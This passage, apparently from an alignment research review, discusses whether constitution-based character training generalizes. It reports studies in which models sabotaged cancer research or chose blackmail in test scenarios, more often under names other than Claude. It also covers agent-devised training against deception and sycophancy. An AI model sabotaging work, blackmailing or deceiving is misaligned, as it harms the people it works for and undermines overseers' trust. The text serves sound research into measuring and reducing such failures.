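The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and emphasize the ones that worked, but their failures show how easily the effect disappears. They had Claude draft the advice and then rewrite it to fit the constitution more closely. When they trained the model on advice about the same dilemmas without the rewriting, its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 19%. A forecaster who knew only that the developers had trained the model to give ethical advice could not have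 predicted whether the training would substantially reduce misbehavior.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long conversations with an automated auditor, and in models up to 4.7 times as large, which is further evidence that training can carry over. These results again come from the most successful methods, and the new tests measured the same problem as the old ones, which requires less generalization than going from advice about copyright to a decision about blackmail.

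An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that character training might stay narrow because it shapes how a model behaves as Claude, and the model does not always act as Claude. They ran several versions of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, changing only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under other names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. They suspect that it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

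The same gap appears in models' answers to questions. After training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5. The first question may test only how well the model can describe the Claude character. A developer who wants to forecast an agent's actions from its answers should therefore ask both questions, and also check whether the agent still behaves as Claude when its instructions give it another name and job.
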